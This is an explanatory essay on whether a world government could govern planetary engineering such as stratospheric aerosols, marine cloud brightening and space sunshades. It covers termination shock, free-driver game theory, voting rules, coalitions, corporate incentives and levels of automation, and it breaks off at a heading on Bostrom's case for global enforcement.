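# Could a world government manage planetary engineering, and would autonomous AI run it?

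## What would have to be managed, and what is a world government?

Planetary engineering is deliberate intervention in a physical system of the whole Earth, especially its climate. Most proposals aim to offset global warming, either by removing carbon dioxide from the air or by reflecting or blocking a small share of sunlight. Researchers call the second approach solar radiation modification (SRM) or solar geoengineering. A large SRM programme would affect every country, but about two hundred states and a growing number of companies have the power to start one, and no common authority governs them. This raises the questions of whether a world government could manage such systems better, and whether it would end up leaving the work to artificial intelligence (AI).

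Elon Musk, the head of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, has proposed AI operators without a world government. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites could prevent global warming by "making tiny adjustments in how much solar energy reached Earth". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Block Out the Sun* reports that someone then asked him how the satellites would share out the adjustments fairly, and what would happen if countries fought over control. Musk answered "Yes", added that tiny adjustments would be enough, and remarked that Earth had been a snowball many times. In a post on 30 August 2026, quoted in full in Qazinform's *Scientists explore giant sunshade to cool Earth* (2026), he wrote that electromagnetic launchers on the Moon would send "sentient satellites" to the Lagrange points, where a craft keeps pace with Earth as it orbits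 the Sun. He wrote that these satellites could solve global warming for about a billion years.

It is unclear how much freedom the satellites would have. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he knows how to save Earth for a billion years* (2026) describes an onboard AI that makes continuous small corrections without waiting for human instructions, but that is the outlet's wording, not Musk's. Gizmodo noted in 2025 that Musk had shared no engineering plan, and Business Today's *It will be game over* points out that the technologies, infrastructure and international agreements for such a system do not exist.

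Musk's reply about fairness didn't address the hard part, which is that even an adjustment that is tiny as a share of sunlight can set countries against each other. Somebody has to set the goal, such as a target global mean temperature, which engineers would call a set point. Somebody needs the authority to act on the goal and to stop others from working against it. And somebody, or something, needs operational control, which means issuing the commands that run the machinery. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, a Bank of England committee has the authority to choose the interest rate, and the Bank's staff carry out the market operations. Software could take over much of the staff's work without changing the roles of the government or the committee.

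Even setting a goal for the climate involves more than choosing a global temperature. Villellas (2026), in *The UK is funding research on a planetary sunshade of 5,000 spacecraft*, reports that dimming the Sun uniformly would cool the tropics more than the higher latitudes, and that global rainfall would drop if shade cooled the world while carbon dioxide stayed high. A government that used shade to cool the world by one degree would therefore also change the distribution of rain, whether or not it intended to.

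Regulators' authority over planetary engineering currently has gaps. In 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission licensed a test satellite from the company Reflect Orbital that will use a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a patch of ground about five kilometres wide. Lawler and Boley (2026), in *The U.S. just approved a giant space mirror*, recount that astronomers and members of the public objected, and that the commission called the harms they raised "unrelated to the Commission's role in authorizing use of radiofrequency spectrum". The commission was responsible for the satellite's radio signals but not for the light it would reflect. A Carnegie Endowment primer for policymakers quotes the environmental law scholars Edward Parson and Jesse Reynolds, who hold that the strongest concerns about solar geoengineering are "not geophysical or technical in character, but social and political".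 The physical differences between the methods still matter, because they determine who could afford to act and how fast.

### The kinds of planetary engineering

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is the form of SRM closest to use. Aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, roughly 12 to 50 kilometres up. Volcanic eruptions have shown that such particles can cool the planet. According to Sky at Night Magazine's *Scientists could dim the Sun as a quick fix*, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled Earth by about 0.5 °C for nearly two years. The cooling takes effect within months and fades about as quickly as the particles fall, so operators would have to keep replacing them.

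The quantities of material are large, but industry already works at this scale. Stardust Solutions, a start-up that has raised 60 million dollars in a single round (Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*), published a manufacturing study in May 2026. The blogger Jon Fleetwood, who fiercely opposes the scheme, quotes the study's main figures in *Stardust Publishes Full Chemical Blueprint* (2026): about 10 million tonnes of silica particles a year would reduce sunlight by roughly 1 percent, and each particle would stay aloft for about a year. People already emit over 80 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year as an industrial by-product, according to Works in Progress' *Sunscreen for the planet*, though most of it stays in the lower atmosphere, where rain soon removes it. Wake Smith, who studies the economics of SAI, estimated in 2020 that it would cost about 18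 billion dollars a year for each degree of warming avoided. Dozens of governments could pay that, which creates the free-driver problem, in which one actor can cheaply impose its preferred amount of cooling on everyone.

Marine cloud brightening works lower in the atmosphere and more locally. Ships or shore stations spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean, which makes the clouds form more and smaller droplets and reflect more light. The salt washes out within days, so an operator could stop quickly but would have to keep spraying, without long pauses, to maintain the effect. Researchers have tried the method over the Great Barrier Reef. Marcus reports that a 2024 trial from the deck of a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, ended almost as soon as it began because residents complained that nobody had consulted them. Cost estimates for a global programme are guesswork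 because they assume fleets of spray vessels that nobody has built.

Carbon removal treats the cause of warming instead of masking it, but it is slow. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, current methods, mostly tree planting, take up about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6 percent of the 37.4 billion tonnes that fossil fuels emit. Machines that filter the gas from the air cost several hundred dollars a tonne or more to run. Even at 100 dollars a tonne, the target that the US Department of Energy set in 2021, removing one year's fossil emissions would cost around 3.7 trillion dollars. No single actor could impose carbon removal on the world by surprise, and the usual problem is that everybody wants somebody else to pay for it.

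A space sunshade, such as Musk's satellites, would block light before it reached the atmosphere. The Planetary Sunshade Institute, a Los Angeles nonprofit formerly called the Planetary Sunshade Foundation, published the most detailed study of the idea so far in October 2026. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research agency, funded it with a £400,000 grant. The institute compared six designs and prefers a fleet of about 5,000 heliogyros, which are solar sails with long thin blades around a central hub. Each would measure 40 kilometres across and weigh 13,000 tonnes. The fleet would sit about 2.36 million kilometres from Earth, near the first Lagrange point, and would block about 1 percent of sunlight, cooling the planet by about 1 °C.

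That makes 65 million tonnes of hardware, which press accounts round up to nearly 70 million. Infobae's *Cómo funciona el proyecto de un parasol espacial para reducir el calor* (2026), which draws on a story in *Nature*, puts this at 1,500 times everything ever launched; Villellas, using an older tally of launches, gets more than 4,000 times. The institute expects most of the mass to come from the Moon, because lifting material from the lunar surface takes about a thirty-fifth of the fuel needed to lift it from Earth. The tonnage looks less extreme beside Stardust's figures, since an aerosol programme with the same 1 percent target would use as much material in six and a half years, but the sunshade's material is harder to deliver because it has to go into space.

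The institute found too many unknowns to estimate the price of a sunshade. Chantal Cappelletti, a space systems engineer at the University of Nottingham, suggested tens of trillions of dollars. At $20 trillion, a sunshade would cost as much as eleven centuries of aerosol injection at Smith's rate, before counting repairs. The institute thinks a sunshade is 20 to 40 years away, and *Roadmap toward a planetary sunshade for space-based solar geoengineering* schedules first operations by 2040 and full capability by 2080. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University who once dismissed the idea as science fiction, told *Nature* that he still would not call it feasible before the end of the century. His view seems more realistic than the roadmap's schedule, which depends on a lunar mining industry that does not exist.

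Cheaper variants also have problems. A dust cloud at the same point would need hundreds of times less mass. Bandyopadhyay's *Dimming the Sun (DimSun) Using Controllable Dust Cloud to Reduce Solar Insolation* outlines one that would cut sunlight by 1.16 percent. But dust drifts, and about 8,300 spacecraft would have to herd it with electric forces, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ombrellone spaziale anti-caldo*. The institute considers this more speculative than the sails. Mirrors in Earth orbit have the worst problems. Villellas cites a calculation by the institute's director, Morgan Goodwin, that cutting sunlight by only 0.1 percent would take 464,000 craft, and that each would have three or four collisions a year.

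### Termination shock

All forms of SRM carry the risk of what researchers call termination shock, the rapid warming that follows if a programme stops and nobody restarts it. Suppose a programme has held the world one degree cooler than its greenhouse gases would otherwise make it. Because those gases are still in the atmosphere, stopping the programme would bring back that degree of warming, much of it within a decade or so. Crops, forests and cities would have years to adapt to a change that would otherwise have taken generations. The Carnegie Endowment lists termination shock among the global catastrophic risks of geoengineering.

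In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Andy Parker and Peter Irvine accepted that termination shock is physically possible but disputed how likely it is. A shock occurs only if SRM is masking a lot of warming, ends abruptly, and stays off. A programme that masks only a little warming can stop without much harm, and operators can phase out a large one over decades. Because aerosols linger, operators would also have some months to resume after an interruption. Parker and Irvine argued that if operators kept spare aircraft and equipment, and a few powerful countries ran the system by agreement, it should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes.

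The argument is convincing for storms, sabotage and bankruptcies, but weaker where one cause disables both the main system and the spare. In 2013, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described such a case, a "double catastrophe" in which a war or pandemic wrecks the societies that maintain the aerosol layer and the survivors then face sudden warming as well. Spare aircraft controlled by the same faulty software would not help either. The argument also fits aircraft much better than sunshades. Nobody would keep a second fleet of 65 million tonnes in reserve, although the shade's 5,000 separate craft would tend to fail one by one. Their position near the Lagrange point is unstable, and each must keep tilting its surfaces to stay there, so a fault that cut off control of the whole fleet would eventually scatter the shade.

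### World government and its alternatives

A world government is a single political authority with binding, enforceable power over all states and people. The political scientist Alexander Wendt gave the idea a more exact form in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He began with Max Weber's definition of the state, an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force in its territory, and asked what would have to be true for the territory to be the whole Earth. He named three conditions:

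- States no longer expect to settle their disputes by war (a universal security community).
- All of them treat a threat to any one as a threat to all (universal collective security).
- A body above them can make binding decisions about the collective use of force (universal supranational authority).

Wendt's world state needs a common structure that can command and enforce a joint response, but it does not need a single ruler or a single army. Countries could keep their own troops, cultures and local politics. He thought a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify. The United Nations does not qualify, because any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can block the council's binding orders, and the council depends on troops that states choose to lend. For planetary engineering, the condition about supranational authority matters most, since it covers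 the case in which one country keeps spraying after the others have told it to stop.

States today cooperate through shared rules and bodies without a common sovereign, an arrangement called global governance. The usual example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone. But a state can leave such a treaty, as the United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020.

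Under polycentric governance, many overlapping and formally independent centres make decisions. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the term in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas. Several space agencies that each flew part of a sunshade under shared traffic rules would be another example. A federal world government could leave many decisions to such centres, so world government and polycentric governance are not strict opposites.

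The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a democratic world government strong enough to prevent challenges to its supremacy, a global dictatorship, or a dominant AI. A singleton could therefore come about without anyone founding a world government, for instance if every state came to depend on one control system that none of them could overrule.

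### Degrees of machine control

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale of automation in 1978, for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Four steps are enough for present purposes. Take a system that sets next month's dose of aerosols:

1. It advises. It recommends a dose, and people decide and give the orders themselves.
2. It acts after approval. It prepares the orders and waits, and if nobody responds, nothing happens.
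3. It acts subject to veto. It announces the dose and goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, so if nobody responds, the aircraft fly.
4. It acts alone. People find out afterwards, if they look.

An autonomous AI chooses and carries out actions without human approval of each one, whether or not people can veto them. One installation can also operate at several levels of autonomy at once. According to TecnoAndroid, operators could change the amount of shade from a finished sunshade within days, and since the climate responds over months and years, a committee would have ample time to approve every change. But no committee could review the constant small corrections needed to keep 5,000 craft on station. An AI could therefore make those corrections while people set the amount of shade, a division of control that the term "AI-run" obscures.

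### What makes such a system complex

The climate and the societies that live in it are complex in a stronger sense than a jet engine. An engine has thousands of parts, but its designers know how each affects the others, and its behavior does not depend on what people expect of it. The parts of the climate and society interact, so shade over an ocean alters rainfall on land, which then affects how much carbon the forests take up. They also respond with delays. The oceans store heat for decades, and a controller that judges its last action too early will overcorrect, like someone who keeps turning up the hot tap while the pipe is still full of cold water. There are also thresholds beyond which an ice sheet or an ocean current may shift into a new state and stay there after the temperature comes back down.

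People would also react to planetary engineering. The Carnegie Endowment warns that governments may put off emissions cuts once they count on geoengineering. That delay would increase both the warming to be masked and the harm from ever stopping. Farmers would plant for the climate they expected the programme to deliver. A country that suffered a drought during the programme would blame the operators, rightly or wrongly, and might send up its own aircraft.

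## Why do rival states and companies struggle to coordinate planetary engineering?

Cutting emissions is expensive for the country that does it but helps everybody, so most countries do too little. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A country that sent up its own aircraft for geoengineering would create a free-driver problem, in which one country could do too much. Martin Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) treated climate change as both problems and argued that a single state could start geoengineering if it believed itself to be in peril.

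### Free riders and free drivers

In a simple example, ten identical countries can each make a cut in emissions that costs the country 5 billion dollars and saves every country, itself included, 1 billion dollars of climate damage. If all ten make the cut, each pays 5 billion and saves 10 billion. But whatever the other nine do, a country's own cut costs it 5 billion and saves it only 1 billion. Each country does best by leaving the cuts to the others, and if all of them reason this way, none cuts emissions.

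SRM reverses the incentives. Suppose cooling costs nothing, and country A wants none, B wants 0.5 °C and C wants 1 °C. Each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. Aerosols can add cooling but can't take it away, so C can bring the total to 1 °C and A and B can't reverse it. C then loses nothing, B loses 0.25 and A loses 1, for a total of 1.25. The best joint outcome is 0.5 °C, where A and C lose 0.25 each, for a total of 0.5.

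The assumption that cooling is free matters less than it seems to. If each degree cost C 0.2 in the same units, C would stop at 0.9 °C of cooling, where the cost of a little more equals its benefit to C. C would buy no cooling only if the price were 2 per degree or more. The free-driver problem therefore applies mainly to aerosols, not to carbon removal and sunshades, which cost far more.

A and B could pay C to stop at half a degree. A would gain 0.75 from the change and B would gain 0.25, while C would lose only 0.25, so any payment between 0.25 and 1 would leave both sides better off. But nobody can enforce the deal, so C could take the money and resume its flights the next year. C would also have a reason to exaggerate how much cooling it wanted, since a bigger threat would bring a bigger payment, and other countries might buy aircraft just to collect money for grounding them. The Wire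 China (2022) reports that some security experts worry about this kind of blackmail.

### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman proposed that countries set the amount of cooling by a vote in which any increase needs a supermajority. In his model, this rule produces the amount of cooling that is best for all the countries together (Weitzman 2012).

In his model, countries can end up with too much geoengineering or too little, and the two errors may not do equal harm. A simplified version shows why a vote can find the best amount. Suppose a tenth of a degree too much cooling harms a country three times as much as a tenth of a degree too little, and harm grows in proportion to the size of the error. Countries vote on each additional tenth of a degree of cooling. Each step brings one unit of benefit to every country that still wants more and three units of harm to every country that has had enough.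 The step is worth taking only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one, so the right threshold is 75 percent. If both errors do equal harm, the right threshold is a simple majority.

If too much and too little cooling were equally harmful, A, B and C would vote for 0.5 °C of cooling, because B and C would support every step up to that point and only C would support going further. With the 75 percent threshold, they would do no SRM, because B and C are only two-thirds of the voters. That would also be the right choice, given how much more harm too much cooling would do than too little.

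In this simplified version, a country gains nothing by lying about its preferred temperature, because its best strategy is to vote yes until it has enough cooling and no afterwards. But the countries must first agree on how much worse too much cooling is than too little, and there they have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The version also gives each country one vote and assumes that the same gap between preferred and actual temperature harms every country equally, which is implausible for countries as different as India and Tuvalu. The result also depends on how losses grow with that gap. If they grow with its square and the three countries want 0, 0.2 and 1 °C, a simple majority would choose 0.2 °C, for a total loss of 0.68, although 0.4 °C would reduce the total to 0.56.

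The most demanding assumption is that the losers will obey the result. If C loses the vote, it could still use its aircraft. Weitzman's rule is a way for a group to make decisions once it can bind its members, but it does not explain how the group gets that power.

### Coalitions and counter-geoengineering

Without a binding vote, countries that want cooling might form a club. Suppose C can't act alone because it needs another country's airfields or military protection. If C teams up with B, the two might compromise at 0.75 °C. If they also admit A, the compromise moves to 0.5 °C.

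| Arrangement | Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SRM | 0 °C | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| C acts alone | 1 °C | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| B and C, without A | 0.75 °C | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.5 °C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

C would want to keep A out, because admitting A would quadruple C's loss. B would rather let A in, but it can't insist if C can find another partner. Each new member of an emissions treaty makes further cuts that benefit the existing members, whereas each new member of an SRM coalition adds another preference about the temperature. Once the coalition is strong enough to deploy SRM, it therefore has little reason to admit more members. Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira pointed out this incentive in 2013.

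How far a coalition could act on that incentive depends on which countries it would leave out. It could exclude a small island state with little harm to its members, but China or the United States could wreck the programme if excluded, so the members would probably invite both, whatever temperature those two wanted. The excluded countries would mostly be weak ones, many of which are also poor and hot and have the most to lose from a bad choice.

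A strong country outside the coalition could try to cancel the cooling. In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, Parker and colleagues (2018) call this counter-geoengineering and stress that its two forms both face deep technical uncertainties. Countervailing means adding a warming agent, such as a powerful greenhouse gas, and neutralising means physically disrupting the reflective layer.

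Suppose A can now warm the world by up to 1 °C and C can cool it by the same amount. Both do as much as they can, and the effects cancel out. B then adds the half degree of cooling it wanted. The world ends up 0.5 °C cooler, which is the joint optimum, and none of the three can improve its position on its own. But B and C have paid for 1.5 °C of cooling to get 0.5 °C. At Wake Smith's figure of 18 billion dollars a year per degree, that would be 27 billion dollars a year instead of 9 billion, not counting what A spent on warming. All three would do better to agree on half a degree of cooling at the start.

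Counter-geoengineering could therefore help bargaining, because C can no longer count on getting its way. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz studied this bargaining problem in 2019. But counter-geoengineering could also make matters worse. If C doubled its fleet and A could not keep up, C could impose 1 °C again unless B joined A in warming, so both sides would have a reason to keep building. Lockley (2019), in *Distributed governance of Solar Radiation Management geoengineering*, describes how one country may be tempted to act because cooling is cheap, and another may then be tempted to reverse it.

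Outside the model, extra greenhouse gas also wouldn't fully cancel the effects of extra shade. Shade reduces rainfall, so a world with both would be drier than a world with neither. A could restore its temperature and still get less rain than before. The threat to warm the planet would be most useful if A never had to carry it out, and it isn't clear that C would believe it.

### Could one state do it alone?

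In the free-driver model, a country chooses its amount of cooling and the cooling happens. A real country would have to keep its aircraft flying for decades, from airfields that every rival could find, to replace sulphur particles that typically last 12 to 18 months, according to Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*

The start-up Make Sunsets releases sulphur dioxide from balloons, but in amounts far too small to change global temperatures. Rivero's *Private companies have raised millions to block the sun* reports that it released just over 240 pounds of the gas, about 110 kilograms, in most of a year. A million tonnes would be about nine million times as much, and changing global temperatures would take several million tonnes every year. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia Business School, told Rivero that this would require thousands of flights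 a year by specialised aircraft, and that governments would at least have to quietly tolerate it. He said that a venture capitalist could not do it, and that even someone with hundreds of billions of dollars would eventually run out of money.

A government has more money and its own airspace, but it also has more to lose. A country that exports 1 trillion dollars' worth of goods a year would lose 20 billion dollars in sales if sanctions cut its exports by 2 percent, which is more than Smith's estimate for a full degree of cooling. Rivals could also refuse to sell it aircraft parts, jam its navigation systems or bomb its runways. With the cost of retaliation included, cooling is no longer cheap for most of the countries that could pay for the aircraft. The free-driver model best fits a great power, or a country that a great power protects.

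Retaliation would work best early, before a sudden stop risked termination shock. After the programme had run for decades, shooting down the aircraft could harm everyone, including the country that fired. Rivals might then tolerate the programme or try to take it over. This would give a state that wanted to act alone a reason to build up quickly and in secret, and its neighbours a reason to react to the first suspicious flight.

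One state could cause an international crisis with far less equipment than it would need to cool the planet. According to The Wire China, US intelligence agencies warned in 2021 of an "increasing chance that countries will unilaterally test and deploy large-scale solar geoengineering". A unilateral test seems more plausible than decades of deployment against determined opposition.

### Rivalry before anyone deploys

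Governments have not yet decided how much cooling they want. The introduction to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), a collection of six articles on the states and industries that might develop, use or govern climate intervention, calls their interests "inchoate but evolving quickly". One reason is that governments cannot tell from the science how cooling would affect their own countries. Climate models consistently project that aerosols would lower the average temperature, but for some regions, some models project more rainfall and others less.

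Not knowing whether they will win or lose from planetary engineering could make it easier for countries to reach a fair agreement, because each has a reason to want protection for the losers. It could also encourage each government to study its own prospects privately and use what it learns to bargain. Governments that can't afford their own research would then have to take their rivals' word for the results.

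Britain has put unusually large sums into public research. According to Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign group that opposes geoengineering, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £57 million SRM fund. China has a large and growing weather modification programme, which differs from SRM because it works over days and smaller areas. But Isabel Hilton, founder of the environmental organisation China Dialogue, told The Wire China that she found the expansion concerning and that American scientists were "talking glibly" about their own research. A paper from the Council of the EU raises the possibility that a state might use geoengineering specifically to gain an advantage over an adversary.

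Aerosols would be a clumsy weapon because winds spread them across whole latitude bands, so an attacker could not ruin one country's harvest and spare its neighbours'. They could be more useful as leverage or as a source of prestige. Danielle Young, a scholar of international politics at the University of Leeds, told Land and Climate Review that scientists tend to plan for multilateral governance of SRM, whereas government and military officials are more likely to think of weapons and power struggles. If officials think that way, they may race to develop the technology even if none of them wants to use it.

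A small example shows how such a race can start. Two rivals each decide whether to hold back or build a secret programme. If both hold back, each gets 4 points. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both prefer mutual restraint. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint earns 4p on average, while building earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A government that is 60 percent confident its rival will hold back will therefore build, and the rival will too if it has the same doubts.

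A war game at Queen Mary University of London produced much the same result with people. Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), which summarises a Wired story, describes the players as scientists, international relations experts, military personnel and former officials. They represented the American and Chinese governments, non-governmental organisations, Indigenous groups and technology companies, among others. Over three stages, set in the present, 2027 and 2028, they had to negotiate an agreement on the technology.

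In the first round, the American and Chinese players refused any rule that might limit their own research or give the other side a technological lead. After news of suspicious research flights and possible technological cooperation, the talks turned into mutual accusations and the players walked out. Some of the suspicions were false in the scenario, but the delegations left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes.

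In the later rounds, news of climate disasters barely changed the players' positions, and they often ignored the data experts had prepared on the likely effects of SRM. A fictional NGO funded by the fossil-fuel industry claimed to support independent research while obstructing cooperation and weakening the scientists' standing. The final round also ended without an agreement. Chip.pl's article describes only failed diplomacy, although its headline uses the word "war".

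The organisers stressed that the game was not a forecast. It was a single exercise, and they had scripted the suspicious flights, so it tested how people respond to suspicion, not how often suspicion would arise. Players also knew that no real crops would fail if they walked out. But their indifference to the climate disasters is harder to dismiss. In the three-country example, the outcome depends entirely on how much cooling each country wants, whereas in London the American and Chinese players seemed to care more about what the other side might gain.

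University of Leeds' *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies* describes the £462,000 project behind the game. The project ran from July 2025 to June 2026 with money from ARIA. One of the partners, the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, has since published *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), a longer-range exercise also supported by ARIA. It sets out four scenarios for 2036, based on more than 100 interviews and on workshops with a further 130 participants. A separate panel of 22 experts identified the factors most likely to matter and how they affect one another.

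All four scenarios assume that emissions have stayed fairly close to their current path, so aerosol injection is still under consideration. Coalitions of like-minded states, anger over the cost of living, self-defence and rivalry shape decisions more than the ideal cases that scientists study do. Climate officials and security officials are also having separate conversations about aerosols, according to the paper. If people who care about fairness stay out of the military and commercial discussions, others will settle the terms.

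The centre observes that every government, whether it favours or opposes SRM, would benefit from an independent way to find out who is doing what in the stratosphere. In the two-rival example, such monitoring could raise each side's confidence above two-thirds without changing what either side wants. It would also have helped in the London game, where some of the accusations were false. It would not stop a country like C, which could fly its aircraft openly.

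The 22 experts found that defensible deployment always came with faster emissions cuts and a credible way to end the programme. That is a sensible standard for a responsible coalition, but a frightened government might not follow it, because a free driver does not need anyone else to find its programme defensible.

### What companies add

Abolishing private investment would not remove the free-driver problem, since the three-country example ends badly even without companies. But capitalism adds other obstacles to coordination by giving some people a financial reason to want a particular climate decision.

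*The strange and totally real plot to blot out the sun* (Mathiesen and Hiar, 2025) profiles Stardust Solutions, the Israeli-American start-up behind the silica particles, which had 25 staff at the time. The company hopes to patent its technology and earn its money as a government contractor, leaving its customers to decide whether to cool the planet and by how much. It agrees with its critics that regulation needs to catch up. Under this plan, Stardust could turn a government with money but no aerospace industry into a free driver, without being one itself. Such a government could hire a contractor instead of spending ten years designing particles and aircraft.

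Stardust's investors will see little return unless some government decides to deploy. But a contractor that won a tenth of the spending on one degree of cooling, at Smith's price, would take in 1.8 billion dollars a year, thirty times the company's 60-million-dollar funding round. Even a well-intentioned company in this position has a reason to play down risks, lobby for an early decision and sell to whichever government is ready first.

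An aerosol programme would become harder to stop as it grew. Governments often continue a project because of the money they have already spent on it, even though past spending should not affect the decision. Britain and France kept paying for the supersonic airliner Concorde long after its commercial prospects had faded. An aerosol programme would have its own factories, airfields and workforces, and the people who depended on them would oppose closure even if the scientific evidence no longer supported the programme.

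Patents could give the supplier more power over governments. A patent usually lasts 20 years, and an aerosol programme could outlast several of them. A government that relied on one company's particle would have to test another before it could switch, and it could not safely stop in the meantime, so the supplier could raise its price. But governments can override patents in an emergency, and a large state probably would. A small state might find this harder, especially if the company kept its manufacturing details secret.

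Fossil-fuel companies have a different stake, because any promise of cheap cooling helps the argument for burning oil, gas and coal for longer. That argument reached a wide public in 2009, when the popular economics book *SuperFreakonomics* claimed that putting sulphur in the atmosphere would be far cheaper than rebuilding the world economy around other sources of energy. In Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, Ted Nordhaus, who used to support research into the technology, recalls the furious response to the book. However, the companies' interest in geoengineering doesn't prove that they have acted on it, and the organisers of the London war game invented its oil-funded lobby group.

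Defenders of private development reasonably reply that companies can hire quickly, try several designs and abandon the bad ones, and that they have a reason to cut costs that a public laboratory lacks. They add that if SRM could prevent deaths from heat, more people would die if it were delayed. Speed is an advantage, particularly for measuring instruments and safety tests. Lower costs are useful but also risky. In the three-country example, C buys no cooling at a price of 2 per degree but buys 0.9 °C at a price of 0.2, so a company that made cooling ten times cheaper would turn C from a harmless country into a free driver.

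Public control does not guarantee openness either. From 1967 to 1972, the US military secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out enemy supply routes, and most members of Congress learned of it only afterwards. The British Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when it set up the agency. A university team failed to consult the residents of Alameda before its cloud-brightening trial. If a state holds elections, its voters could at least remove the government responsible for a planetary engineering programme, but voters in other countries would have no more say over the programme than over Stardust.

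Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the SRM field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. The article covers a three-day meeting in Reykjavik in October 2026, attended by more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders.

### The physical risk and the political risk

David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago and a well-known geoengineering researcher, thinks the physical dangers of solar geoengineering look manageable. *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports his argument, made at a September 2026 event, that researchers had had ample reason to look for serious new risks for 25 years and had found very few. He judged the harms small compared with the benefits, and thought the world needed trusted assessment of existing science more than new science.

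Some of his colleagues see larger gaps. Dakota Gruener, who sat on the same panel and runs the research organisation Reflective, discussed a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics in her interview with Roberts. If an error that large carried through to the temperature, a fleet meant to cool the planet by 0.5 °C might cool it by 1 °C. In the three-country example, 0.5 °C gives the best joint outcome, while 1 °C is as bad as doing nothing. Operators who started small could measure the error and correct it, as long as nobody was rushing them.

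Security analysts start from the politics. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in *Geoengineering*, identify three dangers of any method: it may not work, it may do harm, and it may worsen international tensions. Keith's case mostly concerns the first two, and he accepts that there are "legitimate concerns about governance". His judgement also applies only to relatively small amounts of cooling, balanced between the northern and southern hemispheres. A single careful operator could meet those conditions, but rival programmes might not. A government trying to save its own harvest would have little reason to balance the hemispheres, and two governments that each chose a modest amount of cooling could together produce a large amount.

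Even if a programme were well run, governments would still have to work out whether it was to blame for a disaster. Chip.pl mentions model results that point to less rain in part of sub-Saharan Africa and stronger tropical storms in the Atlantic. Droughts and storms also happen without SRM, so scientists might be unable to say whether the aerosols had caused a particular one. In RAND's *Manipulating the Climate*, the researcher Grisé asks how international law could attribute harm and enforce its rulings. A country whose crops had failed would be unlikely to accept an explanation from the country that had released the aerosols.

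## What would a world government change, and how might one arise?

Countries A, B and C would all gain from a deal that paid C to stop at half a degree of cooling, but without a world government, nobody could make C keep its side. A world government could license the aircraft that release aerosols, ground unlicensed ones and fine any member that broke the rules. C would cut its loss from 0.25 to zero by cheating, so if inspectors always caught cheats, a fine slightly above 0.25 would deter it. If they caught only half, the fine would have to exceed 0.5. Inspectors would probably catch nearly all cheats, because changing the climate takes thousands of flights a year.

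A common authority could also compensate the losers. In 2009 rich countries promised poor ones 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance by 2020, and by the OECD's count they met that goal two years late. A world treasury with the power to tax would not depend on such promises. But who counts as a loser depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the authority sets the cooling at 0.5 °C. If C would otherwise have imposed a full degree, the decision reduces A's losses by 0.75 and increases C's by 0.25, so A should pay C. If there would otherwise have been no SRM, the decision increases A's losses by 0.25 and reduces C's by 0.75, so C should pay A. A court would have to decide whether countries have a right to cool the planet or a right to be left alone, which climate models cannot determine.

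Keeping a programme running would be easier too. If five countries split the cost of one degree of cooling equally, at Wake Smith's figure of 18 billion dollars a year, a member that left would save 3.6 billion and still get the cooling. If enough members left, the aircraft would stop and the warming would return. A world government could tax everyone, and 18 billion dollars is less than 0.02 percent of the world economy. But its legislature could end the whole programme with one vote, whereas several states with their own fleets could cover for one that quit. A careful constitution would require any phase-out to take decades, even if the programme's opponents won an election.

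### What would stay unsolved

People in hot and cold regions would still want different temperatures after their countries merged. A world government could settle the disagreement with Weitzman's voting rule, but its members would first have to agree on how to count votes. India and China would together have about a third of the votes if each person had one, while Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same say as India if each country had one.

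Under a world government, international disputes would become domestic. In 1934 the governor of Arizona sent National Guard troops to the Colorado River to stop construction of Parker Dam, which was to supply water to California. The federal government took Arizona to the Supreme Court and lost, because Congress had never approved the dam. Congress then approved it, and the dam was built without a war, though the states along the river are still arguing about the water. A world government might also keep a dispute over cooling the planet from leading to war, but there would be no guarantee, since the United States had fought a civil war seventy years before the dispute over Parker Dam.

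Factions would also compete to control the programme. Contractors such as Stardust would lobby one government instead of two hundred, and ministries would fight over the budget. A province that blamed the programme for a drought might threaten to secede, and if it had airfields, it would have some of the bargaining power that C has now.

### Bostrom's case for global enforcement

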